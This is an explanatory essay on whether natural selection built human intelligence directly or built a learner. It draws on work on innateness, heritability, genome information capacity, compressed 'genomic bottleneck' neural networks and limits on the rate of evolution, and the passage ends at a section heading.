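# Did evolution design human intelligence, or design something that learns it? The evidence from neuroscience and evolutionary biology

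## What is being claimed, and what are the alternatives?

Human intelligence is the product of natural selection, which changed what our ancestors inherited over hundreds of millions of years, and learning, which changes a single brain over a lifetime. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists have long asked how much of an adult's ability comes from each process. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have recently faced the question too, because they have to decide how much to build into a learning machine before it starts learning.

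The genome is an organism's full set of DNA. The human genome has about three billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Cells use the genome to make proteins, and where and when they make each one guides the growth of a fertilised egg into a body with a brain. The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and each connects to others at a thousand or more junctions called synapses. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, does much of the work of perception, language and planning. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and regulates breathing, heartbeat and many basic reflexes.

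Natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The successful variants become more common. Nobody plans the outcome, so "design" in this debate is shorthand for the fit between organism and task that selection builds up. Learning within a lifetime is a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, and it works largely by strengthening and weakening synapses.

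### Two loops, one inside the other

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) describes evolution and learning as nested loops. The outer loop, evolution, repeats once per generation. In the inner loop, each individual starts life with a brain that grew under the genome's wiring rules, learns, and leaves some number of offspring or none. The number of offspring is the only feedback to the outer loop, so Zador likens evolution to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

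Learning changes synapses directly, whereas selection can change them only through the genome. What an individual learns rarely, if ever, passes back into the genome. The child of two chess masters, for example, does not inherit their knowledge of openings. Darwin thought that habits could sometimes become hereditary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts August Weismann's argument against this in the late nineteenth century. He argued that the embryo sets its hereditary material apart early in development, so nothing the body later acquires can affect it.

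A program that learns to play Pac-Man is a simple mechanical example. The player is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers ("weights") that takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs a move. A separate learning algorithm adjusts the weights, usually in small steps, in whatever direction tends to raise the score. Steven Byrnes (2021) starts from this example in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability). He compares evolution to the learning algorithm and the brain to the network it adjusts.

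The match is loose in one respect, because a brain keeps learning after evolution has shaped it. To reproduce both processes in a machine, researchers could add an outer search around the training. They would try many networks that differ in their number of layers or in how fast their weights change, train each one from random weights, keep the designs whose trained players score best, and vary those designs. Only the design of the learner would carry over, so each new network would have to learn Pac-Man again.

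### What "from scratch" might mean

Byrnes, who works on AI safety, also gives the bluntest version of the claim that evolution designed human intelligence, writing that "evolution designed the human brain algorithm 100% from scratch". He is describing a comparison between evolution and AI training, which he goes on to reject as a forecast of how engineers will build AGI. In this comparison, the outer search (evolution, in the biological case) is the "lead designer", meaning that it finds the operating principles itself rather than tuning a handful of settings in a program that people wrote and understand. Someone inspecting the product might therefore have no idea that it contains, say, a planning routine.

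"From scratch" may mean that selection had no earlier design to work from. That is true over the whole history of life, but less obviously true of human evolution. Zador notes that the basic organisation of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, was in place when placental mammals arose about 100 million years ago, while *Homo sapiens* is only a few hundred thousand years old. Selection on early humans was revising a mammal's brain that already worked, so anyone who uses the phrase in this sense has to specify the starting date.

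The claim that evolution designed human intelligence may instead mean that selection specified the mature abilities. Grammar, counting and the ability to read other people's intentions would then develop from the genome much as teeth do, with experience needed only to keep development on course.

Or it may mean that selection specified a learner that begins without knowledge. Selection then designed only the rules of learning, not what those rules would find. Byrnes calls this "learning from scratch" and proposes it as a hypothesis about large parts of the brain. The term can be confusing because Byrnes also believes that evolution designed the brain from scratch, which is a separate claim and doesn't contradict the first. In the 2021 essay he treats the neocortex as running a learning algorithm that builds a model of the world from sensory input, while a different part of the brain calculates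 the rewards. He compares the genome to the code for training a Pac-Man player, and an adult's thinking to the trained player.

The idea that selection specified mature abilities conflicts with the idea that it specified an empty learner only when both are applied to the same ability. The dispute is about the abilities that fall between breathing and reading. Breathing doesn't have to be learned. Nobody thinks that selection specified reading, because writing is only about five thousand years old.

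### What "innate" can mean

Sorting abilities this way requires a word for those present without learning. The usual word is "innate", which scientists have criticised as vague since the 1890s. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, collected 26 candidate definitions and found fault with all of them. "Present at birth" would include things fetuses learn in the womb and exclude sexual behaviour, which appears years later. "Genetically influenced" would make every trait innate, and "genetically determined" would make none innate, because genes build nothing without an environment.

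According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Samuels defines an innate trait as one whose origin psychology must leave to biology to explain, which mainly means that the organism did not learn it. Brain injuries are a problem for this definition. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, reportedly changed in personality after an iron rod went through his frontal lobe. No psychological process produced the change, yet nobody would call his new personality innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must develop under normal conditions for the species, but it is then difficult to say which conditions count as normal.

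It is also unclear what counts as learning. Mallard ducklings recognise the call of adult mallards better if they have heard their own peeping while still inside the egg, even though the peeping sounds quite unlike the adult call. Mameli and Bateson, who take the case from Gilbert Gottlieb's work, point out that this experience neither teaches the duckling the call nor merely preserves an existing ability to recognise it.

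A different definition comes from embryology. Conrad Waddington was struck by how reliably embryos develop the same body plan despite disturbances, and he called this canalisation. He pictured development as a ball rolling down a valley. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to push the ball off course. In *Innateness and Canalization*, André Ariew (1996) proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalised, meaning buffered against changes in the environment. In one of his examples, female mallards raised entirely among pintail ducks show no interest in pintail drakes, but perform their own species' courtship when they first see a mallard drake.

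Ariew's definition usefully allows for degrees of innateness, but its weakness is that "the environment" includes many different factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery, who compare two North American songbirds. A male cowbird's song depends little on hearing other males, while a song sparrow's depends on it heavily, so the cowbird's song seems more innate by that measure. But the cowbird's song also depends on how females respond to it, and ranking the birds by that factor reverses the order, so they can't be placed on a single scale of buffering.

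Griffiths suspects that the everyday idea of innateness conflates being fixed in development, being typical of the species, and having a function. He and his colleagues tested this with a questionnaire about birdsong. Evidence that a song was fixed, or that it was typical, inclined people on its own to call the song innate, while evidence of function had a weaker effect. When Joshua Knobe and Samuels gave the questionnaire to scientists, the scientists answered much as lay people had, although the sample was small.

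Bundling the properties is a problem because they don't always occur together. Mameli and Bateson cut their list to eight workable definitions and showed, trait by trait, that the same trait can meet some definitions and not others. These are their judgments on five traits under four of the eight.

| Trait | Appears reliably at one stage of life | Buffered during development | Typical of the species | Darwinian adaptation |
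|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming in rats | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fish-catching in ospreys | yes | to some extent | yes | yes |
| Reproductive behaviour of queen bees | yes | to some extent | no | yes |
| Phenylketonuria (an inherited disorder) in humans | yes | no | no | no |
| Belief that water is a liquid | to some extent | not really | yes | possibly |

The osprey example is the most relevant to human intelligence. Suppose a gene variant leads young ospreys to learn to catch fish, and ospreys that catch fish leave more offspring. Selection will spread both the variant and fish-catching, although every bird still has to learn the skill. An ability can therefore be a product of both natural selection and learning. In arguments about the human mind, people often infer that an ability is innate because it is an adaptation, and then that nobody learns it because it is innate. *New thinking,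 innateness and inherited representation* rates this inference as highly unreliable.

The most useful definition of "innate" for separating the contributions of selection and learning is close to Samuels's. A trait is innate if it is present because of how the organism develops and the organism did not acquire it by learning. Showing that the trait is also universal, hard to change, or an adaptation requires separate evidence. Some cases, such as the duckling, will be borderline.

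### Why heritability does not measure innateness

Newspapers often report that intelligence is, say, 60 percent heritable, and readers naturally take this to mean that 60 percent of it is inborn. Heritability is a different sort of quantity. It is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic variation:

H² = V_G / V_P

Here V_P is the variance of the trait (the average squared distance of individuals from the mean) and V_G is the part of that variance due to genetic differences.

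A trait can be innate and still have low heritability. Block (1996), in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, gives the example of the number of fingers on a human hand. Genes cause hands to grow five fingers in any normal environment, so the number is about as innate as a trait can be, yet its heritability is almost certainly very low. The few people with a different number mostly have it because of accidents, or because their mothers took drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy. Nearly all of V_P is therefore environmental, and the ratio of V_G to V_P is near zero.

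The ratio can also change while the genes stay the same. People with phenylketonuria lack a working enzyme for breaking down phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein, and without treatment the build-up damages the growing brain. When everyone ate an ordinary diet, a child's genes determined whether this damage occurred. Doctors now screen newborns and put those affected on a low-phenylalanine diet. Haworth and Davis (2014) write in *From observational to dynamic genetics* that the disorder went from "being 100% heritable to being 0% heritable".

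Heritability studies divide up the variation in a trait, so they cannot detect a trait that everyone shares. The capacity to learn a language at all is such a trait, and the kind that selection might have supplied. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, state that heritability estimates give no information about the relative importance of genes and environment as causes of a trait. They add that the estimates are shaky even as measures of variation, because children get habits and knowledge from their parents as well as genes. Standard estimates of the heritability of IQ are between 0.5 and 0.8, but they fall to between 0.29 and 0.42 in models that allow for this cultural transmission.

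### The rival explanations

The debate over what the mind starts with is much older than genetics. Zador places Plato on the side of nature and Aristotle on that of nurture. John Locke, whose *Essay* of 1689 is behind the phrase "blank slate", traced all ideas to experience. Immanuel Kant replied a century later that a mind can learn from experience only if it already supplies some structure of its own. In the 1920s the behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study observable behaviour and learning, drove the idea of instinct out of most American research. The linguist Noam Chomsky helped to bring it back from the late 1950s. He argued that children reliably learn the grammar of their language even though the speech they hear does not contain enough evidence to settle it, so they must start with some knowledge of grammar. In 1996 Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues responded with the book *Rethinking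 Innateness*, which drew on simulated neural networks to suggest that genes might fix a network's architecture and the timing of its growth, and leave nearly all of the detailed content to learning.

Given that proposal, two camps no longer cover the options, because selection could have supplied knowledge, a way of getting knowledge, or some of each. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* points out that a single general-purpose mechanism could work with inborn knowledge about a particular subject, and that a person may attribute a larger or smaller part of the mind to nature. Four broad explanations of adult human intelligence remain under consideration, and they make different predictions about genomes, brains and babies.

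One possibility is that selection specified the abilities themselves. Zador defends a similar view of animals, arguing that the genome encodes most of their behaviour. He reasons that if two species reach the same adult level of performance, one that starts at 98 percent of that level will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up, because it will breed sooner and lose fewer of its young. If human intelligence came about this way, its main components should appear in infants who have had no chance to learn them. The genome must also have room for these components, which is a serious constraint because it is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one.

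Another explanation is that selection specified a general learner and little else. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, held roughly this view even about birds' nests. He found no evidence that birds inherit knowledge of how to build them, and thought that general powers of reasoning and imitation were enough. Zador's comparison of the two species also shows that selection would favor such a design when surroundings change faster than selection can follow, so that an animal that learns performs better as an adult than one that starts out ready. If this explanation is right, newborns should know very little, one area of cortex should be able to perform another's function, and what people know should depend closely on their experience.

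A middle view is that selection specified a learner together with drives and a rough layout. The drives direct learning by making some outcomes rewarding, and the layout determines which signals reach which part of the brain. Examples include Byrnes's split between a learning cortex and a separate calculator of rewards, and Zador's fruit-eating animal that inherits a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local groves are. If this view is right, infants should show crude preferences and reflexes from the start, and detailed knowledge only where they have had experience. This is the easiest of the explanations to believe, but also the hardest to refute, because a defender can attribute any early ability to the layout and any late one to the learner. It makes definite predictions only once its defenders name the drives and say how extensive the layout is.

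The last explanation attributes much of human intelligence to culture. Other people worked out most of what an educated adult can do, and the adult learned it through imitation, teaching and books. Byrnes counts a culture full of ideas as part of the environment that a human-like learner needs, and notes that early humans faced a chicken-and-egg problem in starting one, since there was no point in sharing ideas with people who did not listen, or in listening to people who had no ideas to share. Culture can also alter the genome. Lala and Feldman cite dairy farming, which began before the gene variants that let adults digest milk had spread, and which made those variants advantageous. They also cite an 18-point rise in average IQ scores in the United States between 1947 and 2002, which was far too fast for genetic change to explain.

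That rise is good evidence that surroundings strongly affect measured intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about what a newborn brain contains, because better schooling or nutrition could raise scores whether the brain is a general learner or has a good deal already built in. Anyone who favors a cultural explanation still has to explain what kind of brain could absorb the culture.

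## How much brain wiring can a genome specify?

Anything natural selection specified about the human mind had to be inherited mainly through DNA, and a genome holds a finite amount of information. Zador used this limit to work out how much of a brain's wiring an animal could inherit.

### The capacity calculation

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. DNA has four letters, so each nucleotide carries at most two bits. The three billion nucleotides of the human genome can therefore carry about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, about an hour of streaming video.

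Suppose the genome contained a list of every connection in the brain. With 10^11 neurons and at least 1,000 synapses per neuron, the list would have at least 10^14 entries. Each entry would have to identify the receiving neuron, and specifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits.

Genome: 3 × 10^9 nucleotides × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits

List: 10^14 connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

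Shortfall: (3.7 × 10^15) / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 600,000

Zador estimates that the gap is at least a millionfold, which is slightly more than his own figures give. His list records only which neurons connect. Recording the strength of each connection would take only a few more bits per synapse, because synapses are too noisy for great precision to be useful.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, compare the worm's genome with its wiring in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). The genome has about 10^8 nucleotides, so it can hold up to 2 × 10^8 bits. A table showing which neurons connect to which needs 302², or about 90,000 bits, less than a thousandth of that capacity. The human genome is about thirty times as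 long as the worm's, but the human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons.

### Corrections in both directions

The figure of six billion bits counts every nucleotide, but most of them apparently do nothing. Geneticists estimate the useful part by looking for DNA where selection weeds out mutations, for example by comparing species to find stretches that have changed unusually little. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) describes a comparison of 240 placental mammals which found that selection had preserved at least 332 million of 2.85 billion human nucleotides, or 11.6 percent. The earlier estimate in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) was somewhat lower.

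Comparisons between distant species can miss DNA that became useful only recently. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, therefore studied variation among living people. Harmful variants tend to stay rare, so an excess of rare variants in part of the genome suggests that selection is acting there. They inferred that mutations are harmful in about 7 to 9 percent of the noncoding genome, which makes up the great majority of our DNA and does not code for proteins. Most of these mutations are only slightly harmful.

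These methods agree that roughly a tenth of the genome matters. That tenth is 332 million nucleotides, so the capacity falls to about 660 million bits, or 83 megabytes, and the shortfall grows to more than five millionfold. Some of this DNA builds kidneys and bones, or keeps cells of every kind alive. Nobody can neatly subtract that part, because embryos reuse the same proteins in different combinations in different tissues, as Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain in *The Genomic Code*.

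The estimate of how much information the wiring requires is inflated too. Zador's figure of 37 bits per synapse assumes that any neuron can connect to any other. If each neuron had only 10,000 possible partners, each synapse would need about 13 bits, and the total would fall to roughly a third. A more serious problem is that the number of synapses sets only an upper limit on the wiring information in a brain, and the actual amount may be far lower. If two neurons of the same type could swap partners without affecting behaviour, the genome doesn't need to specify which neuron has which partners.

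Artificial networks have a lot of this slack. Engineers have deleted 90 percent of a network's weights with very little loss of accuracy, in work cited by Shuvaev and colleagues. But deleting connections would not by itself make a wiring list small enough to fit in the genome. They calculate that a list of the connections in the human cortex, where each neuron contacts only a minute fraction of the others, would still take up about 260 terabytes.

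### What the limit rules out

Even with these corrections, the human genome is far too small to list 10^14 arbitrary connections one by one. A genome of *n* bits can specify at most 2^*n* different brains, which is a tiny fraction of the conceivable wiring diagrams. It can specify only wiring diagrams that have a short description.

A short description can still specify a very large network. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies the wiring for a grid of any size. Zador's more interesting example is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules. That instruction is one sentence long, but carrying it out would take a great deal of computing.

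The small size of the genome therefore doesn't show that people must learn most of what their brains do. It limits how many unrelated details an animal can inherit, and even that number is quite large. Stored as plain text at eight bits per letter, 50,000 eight-letter words would take 3.2 million bits, about half a percent of the functional genome, though development would also need a way to turn the text into circuits. The best reason to doubt that babies inherit a vocabulary is that they learn whatever language they hear.

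A brain that starts without knowledge also needs inherited instructions. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) writes that the genome would have to supply rules for changing synapses, rules for turning what the animal has learned into action, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as learning speed, which can vary by brain region and age. He doesn't assume that this is simple. He writes that the cortex could, in principle, run 50,000 different learning algorithms and still count as learning from scratch. So we can't determine from the genome's limited capacity whether selection produced inborn abilities or an inborn learner.

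### How development wires a brain

Mitchell and Cheney point out that, apart from the sequences of proteins and related molecules, DNA encodes affinity, which is how readily particular molecules stick to particular stretches of DNA. Some proteins bind near a gene and raise or lower its activity. A fertilised egg starts with a stock of such proteins. As it divides, different genes become active in different cells, and the proteins already in a cell affect which genes can switch on next. In this way one cell gives rise to many types of neuron. The genome doesn't have to encode the physics involved, such as protein folding or membrane tension, because that happens anyway.

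Wiring depends on a cell's position as well as its type. One well-studied example is the connection from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps direct the gaze. Neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the colliculus, which therefore contains a map of what the eye sees. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) summarises how this map forms. Cells carry receptor molecules, or the molecules that bind to them, in amounts that change gradually from one side of the tissue to the other. These gradients guide each growing fibre to roughly the right place, so a few genes can arrange a very large number of fibres. Competition between the fibres and spontaneous electrical activity before the eyes open then improve the map.

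Spontaneous activity makes this another borderline case of innateness, like the duckling that hears its own peeping in the egg, because the activity changes the wiring but contains no information about the outside world. The activity may also matter less than it seems to. In ferrets, neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle appear before the eyes open, even when experimenters silence the spontaneous activity.

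Molecules on the surface of neurons can also determine which types of cell connect. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* (Barabási and Czégel, 2021) represents this by giving each neuron a barcode, a string of ones and zeros showing which genes are active. Five digits give 32 possible neurons. One rule might connect every neuron whose barcode starts with 101 to every neuron whose barcode starts with 110. The last two digits can be anything, so four neurons fit each description and the rule makes 16 connections. Giving 10^11 neurons different barcodes would take 37 digits, and writing down a rule of this kind would then take about 120 bits, however many cells it connected.

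Real nervous systems show signs of such rules. Barabási and colleagues report that earlier work with a similar model predicted wiring rules for the worm's gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons. So even an animal with room in its genome for a complete list of connections may not use one. At a much coarser scale, *A generative network model of neurodevelopmental diversity in structural brain organization* (2021) models the layout of large brain networks with one equation, which repeatedly balances a connection's length against its value to the network. Small changes in a few parameters lead to differently organised brains.

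Mitchell and Cheney compare evolution and development to an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle layer. An autoencoder trained on pictures of horses has to squeeze each picture into a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. After training, the half that rebuilds can produce pictures of horses that never existed. In the analogy, evolution does the squeezing, the genome is the set of numbers, and development does the rebuilding. The analogy helps explain why geneticists rarely find a gene for one particular feature. Thousands of genetic variants affect each trait in an animal, much as many of the autoencoder's numbers affect each part of the picture.

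They acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Engineers train an autoencoder by calculating its errors, whereas evolution works by variation and selection. An embryo also has to build its own decoder as it grows, using cells produced by earlier steps. They also acknowledge that biologists have often used the latest technology as a metaphor. Their account describes the genome better than the blueprint metaphor does, because a blueprint corresponds part by part to the finished building. But they don't estimate how much useful behaviour a compressed genome could carry.

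### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

A grid is easy to describe but can't recognise anything. Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short description can produce a network with a specific skill. They used a small neural network, the artificial genome, to generate the weights of a larger one, the artificial brain.

In the first experiment, the large network had to identify handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 units in a middle layer and 10 outputs, which gave it 636,010 adjustable numbers. Each unit had a ten-digit binary label. The small network took the labels of two units as input and output the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair filled in the large network's weights.

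Training alternated between the two networks. The researchers first trained the large network on 10,000 images, starting from random weights. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, used its imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point, and repeated the cycle 500 times. Finally, they had the small network generate a large one and tested it, without further training, on digits it had not seen. They later did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. Guessing would score 10 percent on either task.

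| Task | Compression | Correct before any training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | about 80% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

As a control, the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task. The network fell to chance performance, although it still learned faster than usual afterwards. The initial skill therefore depended on which units the weights connected, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak weights.

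They also hoped that compression would keep what was general and discard what was specific to the task. It didn't do so on the simple task. A network generated for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it had to unlearn the digits first.

Results were better for the network trained on photographs. When the researchers retrained it on photographs of house numbers, the generated weights helped as much as copying all the original weights, even though the small network that generated them had 92 times fewer parameters. When they transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data with generated weights and 4.8 with copied ones. Transferring the last two layers, which were specific to the original photographs, made learning slower than starting from random weights.

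Compression also worked for networks that learn from reward. In the video game BeamRider, the generated network played nearly as well before training as a trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression. In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. With ordinary training, it often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling along on its head or gliding on its back. Networks that had gone through compression ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, but the compression here was less than fivefold.

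These experiments show that compact descriptions of skilled networks exist, at least for tasks of this size. That weakens any argument that a complicated skill must be learned because the genome has no room for it. The experiments don't show that natural selection could find such descriptions. Shuvaev and colleagues adjusted both networks by gradient descent, the standard machine learning method, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. They also fed the results of each round of learning back into the artificial genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic, since it means inheriting what one's parents learned. The "innate" skill also came from training on tens of thousands of labelled digits of the same kind as the test digits. Natural selection acts only through the number of surviving offspring, which is less informative than labelled answers.

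Shuvaev and colleagues reply that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. They appeal to the Baldwin effect, in which animals that quickly learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, until over many generations the behaviour needs hardly any learning. This could happen, but their procedure didn't test it. Better evidence comes from *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013), which used an evolutionary algorithm, a method based on variation and selection. It compared genomes that listed a network's connections with genomes that encoded developmental rules for growing the network. The results suggest that the rules could improve how well the evolved networks learned, though the task was very simple and used rewards.

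A thousandfold compression is also far short of the 600,000-fold compression in Zador's calculation. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible artificial genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a larger brain could allow much greater compression. But that minimum is only the size needed to read the neurons' labels. A genome that small might not produce a network that performs well, and in both image tasks accuracy fell as compression increased.

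### Wiring rules closer to biology

The labels in these experiments came free. In an embryo, something has to give each cell its identity. Barabási and colleagues built a model that includes this step, in which gene activity determines the connections:

W = X O Xᵀ

X is a table of how active each gene is in each neuron (Xᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped), O is a table of how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection, and W is the resulting set of weights. During training, the researchers adjusted X and O and never changed W directly.

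The basic model needed nine genes to match the 93 percent accuracy of an ordinary single-layer network on handwritten digits, and it used 90 percent as many parameters because it had to list every gene's activity in each input neuron separately. The researchers then arranged the neurons on a sheet and let each gene's activity fade with distance from a central point, so three numbers could describe that activity across a layer of any size. A larger network built this way scored above 80 percent with about one four-thousandth of the usual number of parameters.

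That is more compression than Shuvaev and colleagues achieved at a similar accuracy. But Barabási and colleagues also tried a generic method that builds the weights from random numbers, and it did about as well on the larger network. Networks that recognize digits seem easy to compress by almost any method, so this result is weak evidence that biological rules are especially good at compression.

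Gradients may matter more for the kind of layout they produce. In an earlier version of the work, Barabási and Beynon (2021) describe four genes, each most active in a different part of a sheet of neurons. A neuron that takes input only from cells with the first gene active receives signals from one corner, while one that takes input only from cells with two genes active receives them from the strip where the two overlap. Enough such rules divide the sheet into small patches, much as in a convolutional network, the type of artificial network long standard for recognising images. This layout gives the network an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to pick up some patterns more easily than others, but no knowledge of any particular object. The bias suits images because nearby points in an image usually belong together.

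*Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (2026) depends on the stronger premise that wiring rules fit an animal's circuits to the basic statistics of its sensory input before it has any experience. The simulations make this plausible, but confirming it would take evidence from animals.

Barabási and colleagues also tested whether the rules could prepare a network to learn. They used handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each network was trained on one example of each of five characters, with two rounds of small adjustments, and then had to classify new examples. An outer loop changed the genes so that the networks they produced would do well after this brief training. With a tenth of the usual number of parameters, the networks averaged 90.5 percent correct, compared with 89.5 percent for uncompressed networks. With a thousandth, they averaged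 83.2 percent. The test characters were new to the networks, so the genes could not have supplied the answers, only a good starting point for learning.

In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments with photographs, by contrast, the generated networks started at a higher level but then improved at the same rate as any other network at that level. The results probably differ because one group selected for skill at the start and the other for skill after a little practice. Natural selection could favour both in animals.

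### Is a small genome an advantage?

Zador thinks the bottleneck may itself be useful. A learner with too much freedom can overfit, memorising accidents of its training data and then failing on new cases. A small genome might prevent evolution from overfitting by leaving room only for wiring rules that work in many situations. The simulated cheetah fits this idea, and so does the alphabet experiment, in which the uncompressed networks overfit with long training but the compressed ones did not. The failure with pictures of clothing shows that compression doesn't always have this effect.

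Zador adds that evolution could have given humans a much bigger genome. The marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as large, which he takes as a hint that the human genome's limited capacity is a benefit. This is a weak argument, because the length of a genome is a poor guide to how many instructions it contains. Selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the human genome, so the genome could hold several times as many instructions without growing. A shortage of DNA is therefore unlikely to keep the inherited wiring rules short. A more likely constraint is the rate at which selection can add useful information and protect it from mutation.

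## How much could natural selection have written into the genome?

Selection adds information to a genome when some variants reproduce more than others, so the number of births and deaths in each generation limits how much it can add. Since the 1950s, geneticists have tried to calculate the maximum speed of evolution from this limit. Their estimates range from a fraction of a bit to tens of thousands of bits per generation, and much of the argument about inborn human abilities depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

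### Counting deaths

In 1957 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many individuals must die for one version of a gene to replace another throughout a species. He counted only "selective deaths", which include both the extra deaths among individuals that lack the better version and the offspring those individuals fail to have.

Take a population of N individuals with one copy of each gene. A share p of them carry the better version, and the rest have a disadvantage s. Selective deaths in one generation are then s(1 − p)N, while the better version's share grows by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the deaths by the growth removes s, and adding up over the whole replacement gives:

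Selective deaths per replacement ≈ N × ln(1/p₀)

Here p₀ is the better version's share at the start. The total number of deaths is the same whether selection is strong and takes a few generations or is weak and takes many. If the better version starts in one individual in 10,000, the total is about nine times the population. It is roughly double that in animals with two copies of each gene, and Haldane settled on 30 times the population as a cautious figure. He then supposed that a species could sustain selective deaths of about 10 percent per generation, so each replacement would take around 300 generations.

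That 10 percent was a guess. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2021) notes that Haldane gave no evidence for it and that everyone who worked on the problem afterwards repeated it. He also calculated the deaths selection requires by comparing the population with an ideal individual that had every beneficial variant at once, which almost certainly never existed. The better comparison is with the best individual alive. The paper reanalysed an experiment that had grown 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, under eight combinations of climate, watering and crowding. It treated the death rate of the best-surviving type as unavoidable and counted any excess deaths among the other types as selective. The selective share was much higher than 10 percent, which raises the speed limit considerably. Plants in pots can't provide the right figure for apes, but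 there is no longer much reason to trust Haldane's figure of 300 generations.

### From deaths to bits

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura expressed Haldane's cost of selection as an amount of information. He defined the information in a genetic outcome as the negative logarithm of its probability of arising by chance. A variant that spreads from a frequency of one in 10,000 to the whole population adds log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that this is exactly Haldane's cost in different units.

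A species therefore gains information at a rate proportional to the reproduction it loses to selection. Kimura put that loss at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation, and estimated that animals had accumulated around 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian began some 500 million years ago. He derived the 0.199 from a theoretical principle about how mutation rates evolve, and nobody had measured it.

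Much of what happens in a genome never affects the animal, so Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. Worden's limit on how fast selection can add this information, first derived in 1995, is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, where n is the average number of offspring per mating pair. If pairs average four offspring and half survive to replace their parents, the limit is one bit per generation for the whole animal, including the brain, immune system and gut. Worden acknowledges that the derivation wasn't rigorous, but maintains that the limit holds for both sexual and asexual reproduction.

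The physicist David MacKay disagreed. In a 1999 paper, which he later reworked for a textbook, he modelled a genome as G bits and defined fitness as the number of good bits. Every generation, the population doubled and the less fit half died. In a population with random genomes, fitness averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2, so removing the less fit half raises the average by an amount on the order of √G. Sexual reproduction shuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can raise the average by a similar amount. Without sex, the gain falls to about one bit per generation, because offspring are near-copies of their parents and leave selection little variation to act on.

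Worden mainly objects to adding up the bits. Getting half of a protein's sequence right doesn't give half the function, and one missing enzyme can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions. Fitness is therefore more like a product than a sum, and if one factor is zero, the product is zero.

This argument is persuasive for new machinery whose parts all depend on one another, but much less so for adjustments to machinery that already works, where thousands of variants each shift a trait slightly, as geneticists find for most human traits. This is true even if the variants' effects multiply, because a product of many factors close to one behaves like a sum on a logarithmic scale.

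In Worden's example of slow evolution, a new sense organ needs 40 bits, which arrive in ten stages of four bits. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could think of no way for sex to speed this up. But only one organ is evolving in the example. In a sexual species, variants that affect the eye, the liver and the immune system can all spread during the same 1,300 generations, because genetic shuffling brings them together in the same descendants. One death can also remove several harmful variants.

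### Information about genes and information about traits

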